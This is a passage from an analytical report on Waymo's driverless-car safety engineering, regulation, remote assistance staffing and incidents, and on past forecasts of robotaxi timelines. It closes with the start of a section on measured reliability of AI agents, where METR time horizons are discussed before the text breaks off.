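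Duplication helps most when the two parts fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of two braking systems has a probability *p* of failing on a given day, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then roughly βp + p². If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the causes are entirely separate, both fail about once in 100 million days. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, such as a power fault, both fail about once in a million days, or 100 times as often.

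Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. Thick fog, for example, weakens both cameras and lidar. More importantly, all the sensors feed the same software, so adding more doesn't help when the software detects something correctly but misinterprets it, as happened in several of Waymo's recalls.

Maps let the car look up facts it would otherwise have to work out while driving. Waymo explained in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission, that its maps include bus lanes, taxi lanes and railway crossings. The software uses the maps to avoid stopping on tracks, even in slow traffic, and Waymo tests some crossings individually.

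A map can be out of date, so Waymo also shares new information across the fleet. When one car encounters an unplanned road closure, the company can quickly route the others away from it. This only works if the first car recognises the closure, which Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do on freeways.

### Checking the path and stopping safely

Waymo (2026) says the onboard layer that checks each proposed path is independent. The company argues that it is too hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision.

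The check's value depends on how independent it is of the driving model. A check that missed one dangerous path in 100 would cut the number of dangerous paths a hundredfold, but only if its misses were unrelated to the driving model's mistakes. Because the check also uses AI, unusual scenes that cause errors in the driving model may cause errors in the check too. Separate training data would reduce that risk more than separate code does.

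The recalls also suggest that the check is better at preventing collisions than at catching paths that are physically clear but wrong to take. It did not stop Waymo's cars from driving into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses. A closed lane may contain nothing to hit until the car reaches the workers.

When a car can't continue, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a safe place. Waymo says the software considers free kerb space, other road users, parking law and the type of road. The software uses the same method for an ordinary drop-off as for a fault. This is good engineering, because hundreds of thousands of routine stops each week also test the emergency procedure. But routine stops mostly happen beside a kerb, so they are a much weaker test of stopping on a freeway with no shoulder, where stopping can be more dangerous than continuing.

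### Operating limits and staged expansion

Waymo's permitted operating domain in California covers every type of road, all speed limits, all hours, rain and fog, and excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The actual service is narrower because Waymo can restrict some or all of its cars by time of day, road feature or weather. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) describes the largest recent example. The permitted domain is therefore a poor guide to the conditions in which Waymo achieved its crash record.

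Two state agencies control expansion. According to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars may use public roads. The utilities commission decides whether a company may charge passengers and reviews its plan for keeping them safe.

Waymo has gone through this process one area at a time. The commission first let it carry passengers, with a safety driver, in July 2019. In December 2022 Waymo applied to run a paid driverless service in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, and the commission approved it eight months later. The commission added parts of Los Angeles in March 2024 and San José in May 2025. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission agreed on August 14, 2026, after asking how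 Waymo would protect riders during a major disruption and stop children from riding alone.

The split between the agencies can leave some objections unconsidered. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut. Commission staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads and that the protest was outside the scope of their review.

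Waymo also has its own stages for expansion. It usually starts in a new place with a trained driver at the wheel, then runs driverless trips for employees, and then opens the service to the public. On Phoenix freeways, employees began riding without a driver in January 2024, almost two years before the public could.

Each stage limits how many people a fault can hurt, but the evidence it provides is weaker than it looks. Waymo notes that its trained drivers are more likely to take over in atypical traffic, so the supervised stage provides the least evidence about the situations that later cause recalls. The employee stage removes that problem but covers far fewer miles than a public service. By the rule of three, a million miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate was below about 3 per million miles, only slightly below the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo's long freeway trial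 did not prevent the construction-zone failures that began five months after the public launch.

### Approving a software release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. For a new release in San Francisco, the main claim might be that the software poses no unreasonable risk on the city's streets at any hour. That claim would depend on narrower ones, for example that the car can stop after one of its computers fails, that it yields to pedestrians at night, and that remote staff can handle the expected number of requests. Engineers then have to support each of these narrower claims with test results or analysis.

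*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes an early version of the company's process for approving its driving system. Waymo reviews the evidence for a particular operating domain, decides whether the system is ready, and then monitors whether performance on the road meets the targets used in that decision. It refines the targets as the fleet collects more data. Throughout the process, Waymo aims to avoid unreasonable risk, a criterion it takes from established automotive safety standards.

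Waymo published its criteria for approving a deployment in *Safe to deploy* (2025) and said it was already using them. The evidence comes from tests of individual components and from driving in simulators, on closed courses and on public roads. Outsiders can now ask whether the criteria leave out something important, but they still can't check a particular approval without its test results.

Deciding what counts as "unreasonable" also takes judgment. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a rare failure near schoolchildren was acceptable, even given the same predicted crash rate. Waymo makes that judgment about its own product, although regulators can overrule it by restricting a permit.

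The process has missed serious faults. Two months after Waymo published its criteria, it released the software that led its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Reviewers can weigh only the hazards that the tests cover, so monitoring after release has to catch the rest. In this case the monitoring depended partly on outsiders, as the Austin school district reported violations and NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, almost two months before Waymo filed its recall. Every car had an update meant to fix the fault by mid-November, yet the district reported further incidents on January 12 and 14, 2026, according to the NTSB.

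### What remote workers see and send

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for remote help, and the system assigns an available worker certified for that type of question. The workers don't continuously watch the cars for problems. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, that its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed.

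The worker can look through the car's cameras and answer a question or suggest a route. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstruction or making a multi-point turn. The worker can also play recorded messages through the outside speakers, for example to ask another driver to back up. Answering usually takes seconds, and the worker then returns to a general pool.

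While a request for help is pending, the car's software still controls whether it drives or waits. Waymo says the car resolves most requests before anyone answers, and that it can reject a suggestion that looks unsafe. In one of the company's examples, a worker suggested a path around an obstacle, but a cyclist was about to enter that path, so the car waited until the road was clear before setting off.

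A more senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing. Its members all work in the United States, while about half of all remote workers are in the Philippines. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Markey's staff worried about the delay on long-distance connections. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. This difference hardly matters when a worker is advising the car, because the worker needs seconds to understand the scene. The bigger risk is that the scene changes during those seconds, so the car needs to recheck any suggestion before acting on it.

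In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including a several-day visit to one of its centres. It confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide and that the work met the guide's definition of assistance rather than driving. Such an audit can verify training and procedures, but it doesn't measure how often workers give wrong answers.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

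Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only detailed public staffing figures for a large American fleet. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Each week, the cars drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week (70 × 168). The weekly totals come to about 340 miles and 34 rides per hour of duty. On average, each ride used a little under two minutes of a remote worker's time, including time spent waiting for requests. A taxi driver who completed two rides an hour would spend 17 times as long on each one.

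The ratio of 43 cars per worker overstates how busy the workers are, because many cars are parked or charging at any moment. If moving cars averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 would be on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per worker. Waymo would need nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks to keep 70 on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays and training.

These figures put a firm limit on labour, but not on how often the cars request help. If a typical request took two minutes and workers were busy half the time, each would handle 15 an hour, or one for every 23 miles of driving. If it took 10 seconds and workers were always busy, each could handle 360 an hour, or slightly more than one per mile. The rate could be even higher, since a request that the car resolves by itself may use no labour.

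Senator Edward J. Markey asked each company how often its vehicles request help and what share of those requests change what the vehicle does. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reported that all seven companies declined to disclose how often their workers intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about performance, because most need no answer. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the request count alone, but it doesn't apply to publishing the share of requests in which a person's answer changed the car's plan.

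California's stoppage data offer a partial substitute. Remote staff there helped stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the whole fleet in February would have needed help with about 19,600 stops a week, or one for each worker every 36 minutes. The estimate is rough because it applies a later rate from one state to every city and omits requests from moving cars. It still suggests that helping stopped cars took up a small part of the workers' time, unless each case was very long.

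Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen substantially. Motional, which Hyundai controls, gave Markey one of the few figures that show a change over time. About 90% of its remote sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by March 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better software, which is probably right, but the share could fall without the total number of sessions falling, so the figure doesn't show that its cars need less help overall.

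A newer staffing figure from Waymo would be more informative. At the February ratio, Waymo would need about 105 people on duty for the 4,488 driverless cars that Rivers reported in November. If it still managed with 70, or about 64 cars per person, that would be good evidence that the cars needed less human help.

Averages also don't show how long cars could wait for help in an emergency. If the 829 cars affected by the San Francisco power cut had all sent requests at once, and all 70 workers had handled nothing else, each worker would have had about 12 requests. At 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about six minutes, and might then have reached another dark signal at the next junction. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its remote workers' load and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which is sensible but only helps if the company acts before the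 queue forms.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote assistance happened at 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo approached an Austin school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus in the next lane on the bus's side.

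A Waymo vehicle sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No." The vehicle then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Markey's office argued that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, although the incident doesn't show that the safeguard never works. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. It is much harder for the car to reject a false answer when it requested help because its software was uncertain.

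Some simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose the car had been 90% confident that the signals were active, and workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

The worker's answer would probably be right, but the car should still not drive on, because an 8% chance of illegally passing a school bus is far too high when the alternative is a short wait. A better rule for high-stakes questions might be to ask a second worker whenever the first answer contradicts the car's own estimate. Waymo has not disclosed that estimate, so it is unclear whether the rule would have prevented this case.

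Markey's office criticised Waymo for using overseas workers without American driving licences, and asked whether this worker had one. This worker was at a centre in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented the mistake.

Even rare mistakes by remote workers can matter in a fleet that crashes so seldom. If one in 1,000 of their answers to stopped cars were dangerously wrong, the fleet would receive 4.9 dangerous answers per million miles at the rate at which stopped cars get help in California, which is seven times the fleet's rate of injury crashes. Most of these answers would injure nobody, and the car would catch some of them, but remote workers' answers still need to be tested as carefully as the software.

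### From advice to remote driving

Companies differ in what they let remote workers do. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told Senator Markey that their workers cannot drive a vehicle remotely. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a lane on a high-speed road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

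Tesla goes further by letting its workers take direct control of a car once it has slowed to 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. In its reply to Markey, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's office cites research that found a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, and a car going 10 mph travels more than 4 feet in that time. Tesla did not give Markey its delay figures. The low speed limits the harm, but remote employees were driving in three of the robotaxi crashes that Tesla has reported. Those crashes are relevant to judging Tesla's service but provide little evidence about its driving software.

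### Roadside crews

Some problems need a person at the car. Waymo uses its own roadside teams and outside towing companies to retrieve vehicles. Police can scan a code on the window to reach Waymo, and a remote worker can then let an officer drive the car. A separate rider support team talks to passengers and usually answers calls within a minute.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a simpler support job in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car can't close it, so a gig worker accepts the task through an app called Honk and goes to shut it. Better driving software wouldn't remove this job, though powered doors might.

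The 70 remote workers are therefore a small part of the staff, as Waymo told Markey when it listed the mechanics, cleaners and electricians it relies on. Their direct cost is probably modest. If a remote worker cost $30 an hour, remote help would cost about 90 cents per ride, or 9 cents per mile, based on the February figures. The hourly rate is only illustrative, since Waymo's real labour costs are unknown. The estimate also leaves out roadside crews, whose travel time could make a single retrieval cost as much as remote help for dozens of rides.

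### Whether remote help makes the cars less autonomous

Brooks calls Waymo's service a "watered down system" compared with the taxis that companies once promised, which were supposed to drive without human intervention. He contrasts it with the warehouse robots of his own company, Robust AI, which have no remote operators. The comparison is a little unfair, because those robots can also rely on human help. They move slowly, and any nearby worker can grab a robot's handle and redirect it. Brooks has also been scoring his own forecasts about driverless taxis since 2018, and a strict definition makes them look better, though he agreed to count services like Waymo's for one forecast.

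Koopman argues that remote workers do part of the driving, even though Waymo describes a worker's answer as just one more input to the car. He points out that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a computer for decades, so supplying an input can be part of driving.

Waymo says that its software performs the whole driving task at all times and that remote workers only provide context. This is persuasive for steering, braking and avoiding collisions, because nobody in Michigan or the Philippines could brake for a child in time. The software must therefore be the main reason for the low rate of pedestrian injuries. Waymo also says that if the connection fails, the car can continue safely to a suitable place and pull over.

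Koopman is closer to the truth when the task is interpreting an ambiguous scene. The Austin car had stopped on its own and drove on after the worker answered, so it did not treat the answer as background information. The worker's mistake led directly to an illegal manoeuvre, even if the worker is called an adviser.

The two sides disagree more about what "autonomous" should mean than about how the cars work. Under SAE International's definitions, a car that can always bring itself to a safe stop can be Level 4 even if it sometimes needs help to finish the trip. A customer going to the airport may care more about whether the car can finish the trip. Waymo could show how much its cars depend on remote help by reporting how many trips the cars would have completed, and how many rules they would have broken, if no remote worker had answered.

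## How long driverless service took and how well it was forecast

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and by about 2014 its cars could give a nearly perfect demonstration ride. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020 and reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026. Going from an impressive demonstration to a small service took about six years, and going from there to a large one took more than five. Most people who predicted dates for these steps were too optimistic, although one of the best-known sceptics also made some large mistakes.

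| Date | Event | Years since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Near-perfect demonstration rides | 5 |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | 11 |
| Early 2023 | One million rider-only miles | 14 |
| November 2025 | Public rides on freeways | 16 |
| February 2026 | Ten metropolitan areas | 17 |
| October 2026 | Fifteen metropolitan areas | 17 |

### From demonstration to first service

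Cars could drive themselves fairly well long before 2009. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google hired several engineers from DARPA's races, and by 2010 its cars had completed ten chosen routes of 100 miles each without the driver stepping in.

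A short ride can't distinguish a good self-driving system from one that is ready for service. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's AI team, has recalled taking a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thinking the technology was very close. A car that needs a person to take over once every 100 miles on average will complete a 20-mile ride without help 82% of the time. At one takeover per 1,000 miles, the figure is 98%. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash only about once in 265,000 miles.

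Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017, but did so sparingly. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, its cars drove 65,000 miles without a driver between January 2019 and September 2020, compared with 6.1 million miles with trained drivers in 2019 alone. Even if nobody was hurt in the driverless miles, by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as 46 injury crashes per million miles, about 12 times the human benchmark. When Waymo opened the service in October 2020, its evidence of safety came almost entirely from supervised driving and simulation.

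### Disengagement reports

The longest public record from before the launch comes from California, which requires companies that test with a safety driver to report their "disengagements" each year. These are occasions when the driver took over because the technology failed or safety required it.

Google's first report listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,200 miles. The distance between disengagements rose to about 5,100 miles in 2016, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement in five years, or 1.4 nines, and a doubling about every 13 months. In 2021 the distance fell to about 8,000 miles, as Waymo did much more of its testing in San Francisco. The software probably hadn't become four times worse, since a company that tests on harder streets will report more disengagements. Companies can also improve their figures by testing on easier streets.

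The reports have other flaws. Companies decide for themselves which takeovers were needed for safety. Small samples can also produce impressive figures. In 2019, Baidu reported a longer distance between disengagements than Waymo, based on six events. Most takeovers do not prevent a crash. Google simulated what would have happened without them and found that 13 of its first 341 had prevented a contact, or one every 33,000 miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reports 29 such takeovers over 6.1 million miles in Phoenix in 2019, or one every 210,000 miles. The difference also suggests a large improvement before launch, of about 0.8 nines, though Phoenix has easier roads.

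Actual collisions changed much less. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, published in 2017, counted 22 collisions for Google's 60 test cars over 1.05 million miles, or 21 per million. That is almost the same as the 20 contacts in Waymo's first million miles without a driver. Other people probably caused most of the early collisions. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of all the companies' reports, found the automated car at fault in one accident out of twelve. Safety drivers also prevented some collisions, so the early rate is a poor measure of how well the software drove.

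### Growth in miles

Waymo (2023) announced its first million rider-only miles more than two years after the Phoenix launch. The total then grew much faster, from 7.1 million miles in October 2023 to 271.3 million in June 2026, doubling about every six months.

The pace slowed during the period that average covers. The table uses totals from Waymo, from its researchers' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* and from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

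| Through | Rider-only miles (millions) | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | |
| January 2025 | 56.7 | 5 months |
| September 2025 | 127 | 7 months |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 7 months |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 8 months |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 10 months |

In the four areas that Waymo has reported throughout 2026, its cars drove 44.5 million miles in the first quarter and 47.5 million in the second, an increase of 7%. The published total leaves out Waymo's newest cities, so the whole fleet's mileage is growing faster than this.

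Waymo's rides in California are growing more slowly than its miles. Hubbard found that the company's California mileage nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while September's rides were up 50% on a year earlier. September's weekly rides were only about 8% above the previous peak, in April. Mileage is therefore a poor measure of the fleet's useful work, although miles driven empty still add to the safety evidence.

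### Why the injury reduction looks flat

Waymo's advantage over human drivers barely changed as its miles grew 38-fold. The usual comparison is an 85% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles and 82% at 271.3 million. The 85% comes from Waymo's summary of Kusano (2023). The paper's current abstract, which differs from the summary by only one crash, gives 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, an 80% reduction.

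With four crashes against 20 expected, the true reduction could have been anywhere from 49% to 95%. Waymo's later figures are much more precise but cover only six months. They show an 82% reduction through December 2025, and again in March and June 2026.

The software could have improved without changing this percentage. Waymo has moved into busier places. Phoenix, where human drivers crash least, supplied 56% of its driverless miles through 2024 but only 34% through June 2026. The human benchmark also rose from 2.80 injury crashes per million miles in the first study to 3.90 in December 2025, then fell to 3.77 in June 2026, partly because the mix of streets changed and partly because Waymo changed how it calculates the benchmark. Crashes caused by other drivers also limit how far Waymo's rate can fall.

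Splitting the crashes by type gives some evidence of improvement. The total for front-to-rear and secondary crashes, which depend most on other drivers, rose from 68 through December 2025 to 111 through June 2026, a slightly higher rate per mile than before. The total for all the other types Waymo lists rose from 43 to 56, so their rate fell by about half, from 0.25 per million miles through December to 0.13 afterward. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. This is what we would expect if the software were improving and other drivers were not, but the evidence is weak, particularly because the crashes could be grouped in many other ways.

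Light contacts have also become less common. California's rate fell from about 10 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third, the lowest of the seven quarters that Hubbard examined. The extra empty miles could explain some of the drop, since cars without passengers make fewer stops at the kerb, but the rate per ride also fell, by about 29%.

This evidence does not support a forecast in which failures keep falling steadily as a fleet gains experience. Waymo had 183 injury crashes by June 2026. It would have had about 19 if its injury crash rate had halved each time its total mileage doubled, starting from four crashes in the first 7.1 million miles. The record is compatible with slow improvement, or with faster improvement in the crashes that Waymo can control, but it rules out anything like a tenfold reduction in all injury crashes.

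One likely reason is that Waymo sends cars to harder streets once its software is good enough for them, so progress appears as a larger operating domain instead of a lower crash rate. Waymo also scaled up only after its cars were much safer than human drivers. Most of the measurable gain in reliability came in the years when outsiders could judge it only from disengagement reports.

### Christiano's bets on ten cities

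In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, at 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

He lost, because by July 2023 only Phoenix clearly met the standard, with San Francisco and a few other cities debatable because of waiting lists or limited hours. He later thought he should have said 30% to 40% given the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. His 60% scores 0.36, a forecast of 35% scores 0.12, and a sceptic's 10% scores 0.01. The sceptics did better on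 this question, but one outcome isn't enough to tell whether 10% was well judged or was overconfident and happened to be right.

In July 2023 Christiano made another forecast. His median was that in about two and a half years, around January 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. About a month after that median date, on February 24, 2026, Associated Press (2026) reported that Waymo was expanding to its tenth metropolitan market, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando opening together.

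A strict judge might choose a later date, because only invited riders could use the service in the four new cities at first, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Houston did not open to everyone until August 20 (Waymo, 2026). By that standard, Waymo reached ten markets at least seven months after his median. But the invitations were hardly exclusive, since more than 100,000 people had ridden in Houston by then, and nearly 150,000 had ridden in Dallas before Waymo opened it to everyone. Orlando is also not among the 50 largest cities, though San José, which is inside Waymo's Bay Area territory, could take its place.

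On any of these readings it was a good forecast. It was also partly lucky, because Christiano made it while Cruise was expanding quickly too, three months before Cruise stopped driverless operation. His original bets look less bad given that he expected ten cities within a little over seven years and it took almost ten years.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions on January 1, 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. The table shows the ones most relevant to robotaxis.

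| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pickup points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| A similar service in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten areas in February 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 areas in October 2026 |
| Pickup and drop-off anywhere within an area of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

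In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. That is true of his list as a whole, which also covers flying cars, electric cars and space travel, but his table shows that he was much too pessimistic about robotaxis. He acknowledges that San Francisco got, eight years early, a service that looks and feels like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. He declines to count this as a miss because remote staff can help the cars.

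If any remote help disqualifies a service from counting as driverless, none of these things has happened, and Brooks has made no mistakes. In mid-2026 he relaxed the definition so that Waymo could count towards his 50-city prediction, and declared that prediction correct 18 months early. He is almost certainly right, because Herger (2026) reported in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that Waymo was preparing about a dozen more US cities, which would bring it to about 27. But the looser definition should then apply to his 2032 prediction too, which would make that one far too pessimistic.

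"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right because they fail only if something arrives before the stated date, which favours sceptics. Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. There is still no such lane, so he was correct, but he would also have been correct if he had said 2019 or 2026.

His more recent forecasts have a mixed record. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year, and it did so within eight weeks. He also wrote that Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment. Tesla began carrying passengers in it that September, though only on a small scale.

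### What the companies promised

Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had target dates of 2025 or earlier, and by his count none of those has come true yet. He chose the examples and applies his strict definition, so the chart may exaggerate how badly the industry did, though it is hard to find an executive from that period whose predictions were too cautious.

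Waymo's plans were among the most ambitious. On May 31, 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans (Lee, 2025, *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*). Lee was covering the industry closely at the time because he believed large-scale commercial service was about to begin. More than eight years later, Waymo's driverless fleet was 4,488 cars, about 7% of that number. "Up to" made the deal an option rather than a firm order, but Waymo would not have negotiated for 62,000 vehicles if it had expected to need only a few thousand.

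Elon Musk's predicted dates for Tesla were further off. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not begin removing its safety monitors until January 2026, and that October it had only about 1,000 robotaxis, some of which may still have had monitors.

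Shorter-range forecasts did little better. Brooks records that in October 2025 Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then in November spoke of doubling a fleet that had started with about 30. Musk also wanted the service in six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, but it reached none of them in time. Ambitious targets may motivate engineers, as people often argue in defense of missed dates like these, but that is a reason for outsiders to give the targets very little weight as forecasts.

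Waymo has become more reliable about where it will open. In 2025 it added Austin and Atlanta as promised, and it opened all five of the cities it had announced for 2026 by the end of February. Its targets for volume look harder to meet:

- **Rides.** In February 2026 Waymo said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. California had 357,000 a week in September, so the rest of the country would need nearly twice as many.
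- **Cars this year.** Stumpf reported a goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars in mid-November.
- **Cars next year.** DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a goal of 20,000 by the end of 2027, which Waymo would fund partly from $5 billion of new debt. The fleet would have to double about every six months. It grew by 46% in the 11 months to November 2026.

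### What caused the delay

Technology, regulation, money and the pandemic all slowed driverless cars, and the delays overlapped. Comparing places and periods gives some idea of how much each mattered.

Before the first public service, the main obstacle was technology, including the difficulty of knowing whether the cars were safe enough. Arizona had few rules for driverless cars and Waymo had Alphabet's money, so Waymo could have taken the driver out of far more of its Phoenix cars in 2019. Yet its driverless mileage over 21 months was only about 1% of its supervised mileage in 2019 alone. The obvious explanation is that Waymo did not yet trust the cars enough.

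The pandemic had a smaller effect. Waymo suspended its Phoenix service, which still used safety drivers for most rides, in March 2020 and reopened it without them in October. Even if all seven months were lost, they account for only about a tenth of the time between the 2014 demonstrations and the launch. Christiano thought the pandemic was also a major setback for ride-hailing, which could have delayed launches in later cities by making the business less attractive.

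Regulation delayed service in some cities. Waymo waited eight months for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and nine months between the two state approvals it needed for San Diego and Sacramento. But eight of its first ten metropolitan areas are outside California. Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017, and Waymo didn't open its first public service there until 2025, so state law cannot explain most of that wait.

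Money and manufacturing probably matter more now. Brooks notes that Waymo raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion and had 1,500 cars that May, with 2,000 more on the way. A company with software good enough for a city still needs cars, depots and staff to serve many people there. The empty miles in California suggest that demand may also be a constraint, although Hubbard points out that Waymo may have been positioning cars for new territory.

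Technology still limits the hardest parts of driving. Waymo withdrew from freeways a year after it began offering freeway rides to the public. California's ban forced part of that withdrawal, but the state imposed the ban over a software fault, so it makes little sense to blame the delay on regulation alone.

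## Measured reliability of general AI agents

A general AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Developers rarely publish anything like a crash rate for these agents. The best-known measurement is the length of task an agent can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It reached 27 hours in November 2026. A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, and there is much less evidence on which tasks agents can complete at least 99% of the time.

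### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take. Each agent usually tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

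The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals start each task with little background knowledge, as a new hire would, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time. A program can check whether each task succeeded, which is not true of most office work.

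By May 2026 these tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Single estimates can be very noisy. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median forecast in January was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. In March, after METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called her forecasts much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, so the jump early in the year may have been partly noise,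 although the November estimate used different tasks.

Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure is therefore little evidence of how well models do work whose quality is hard to check.

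### Higher success rates

Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If faulty tests made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess about the growth rate, but the current 99% horizon is still unknown.

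### The constant-hazard model

The simplest way to estimate it comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

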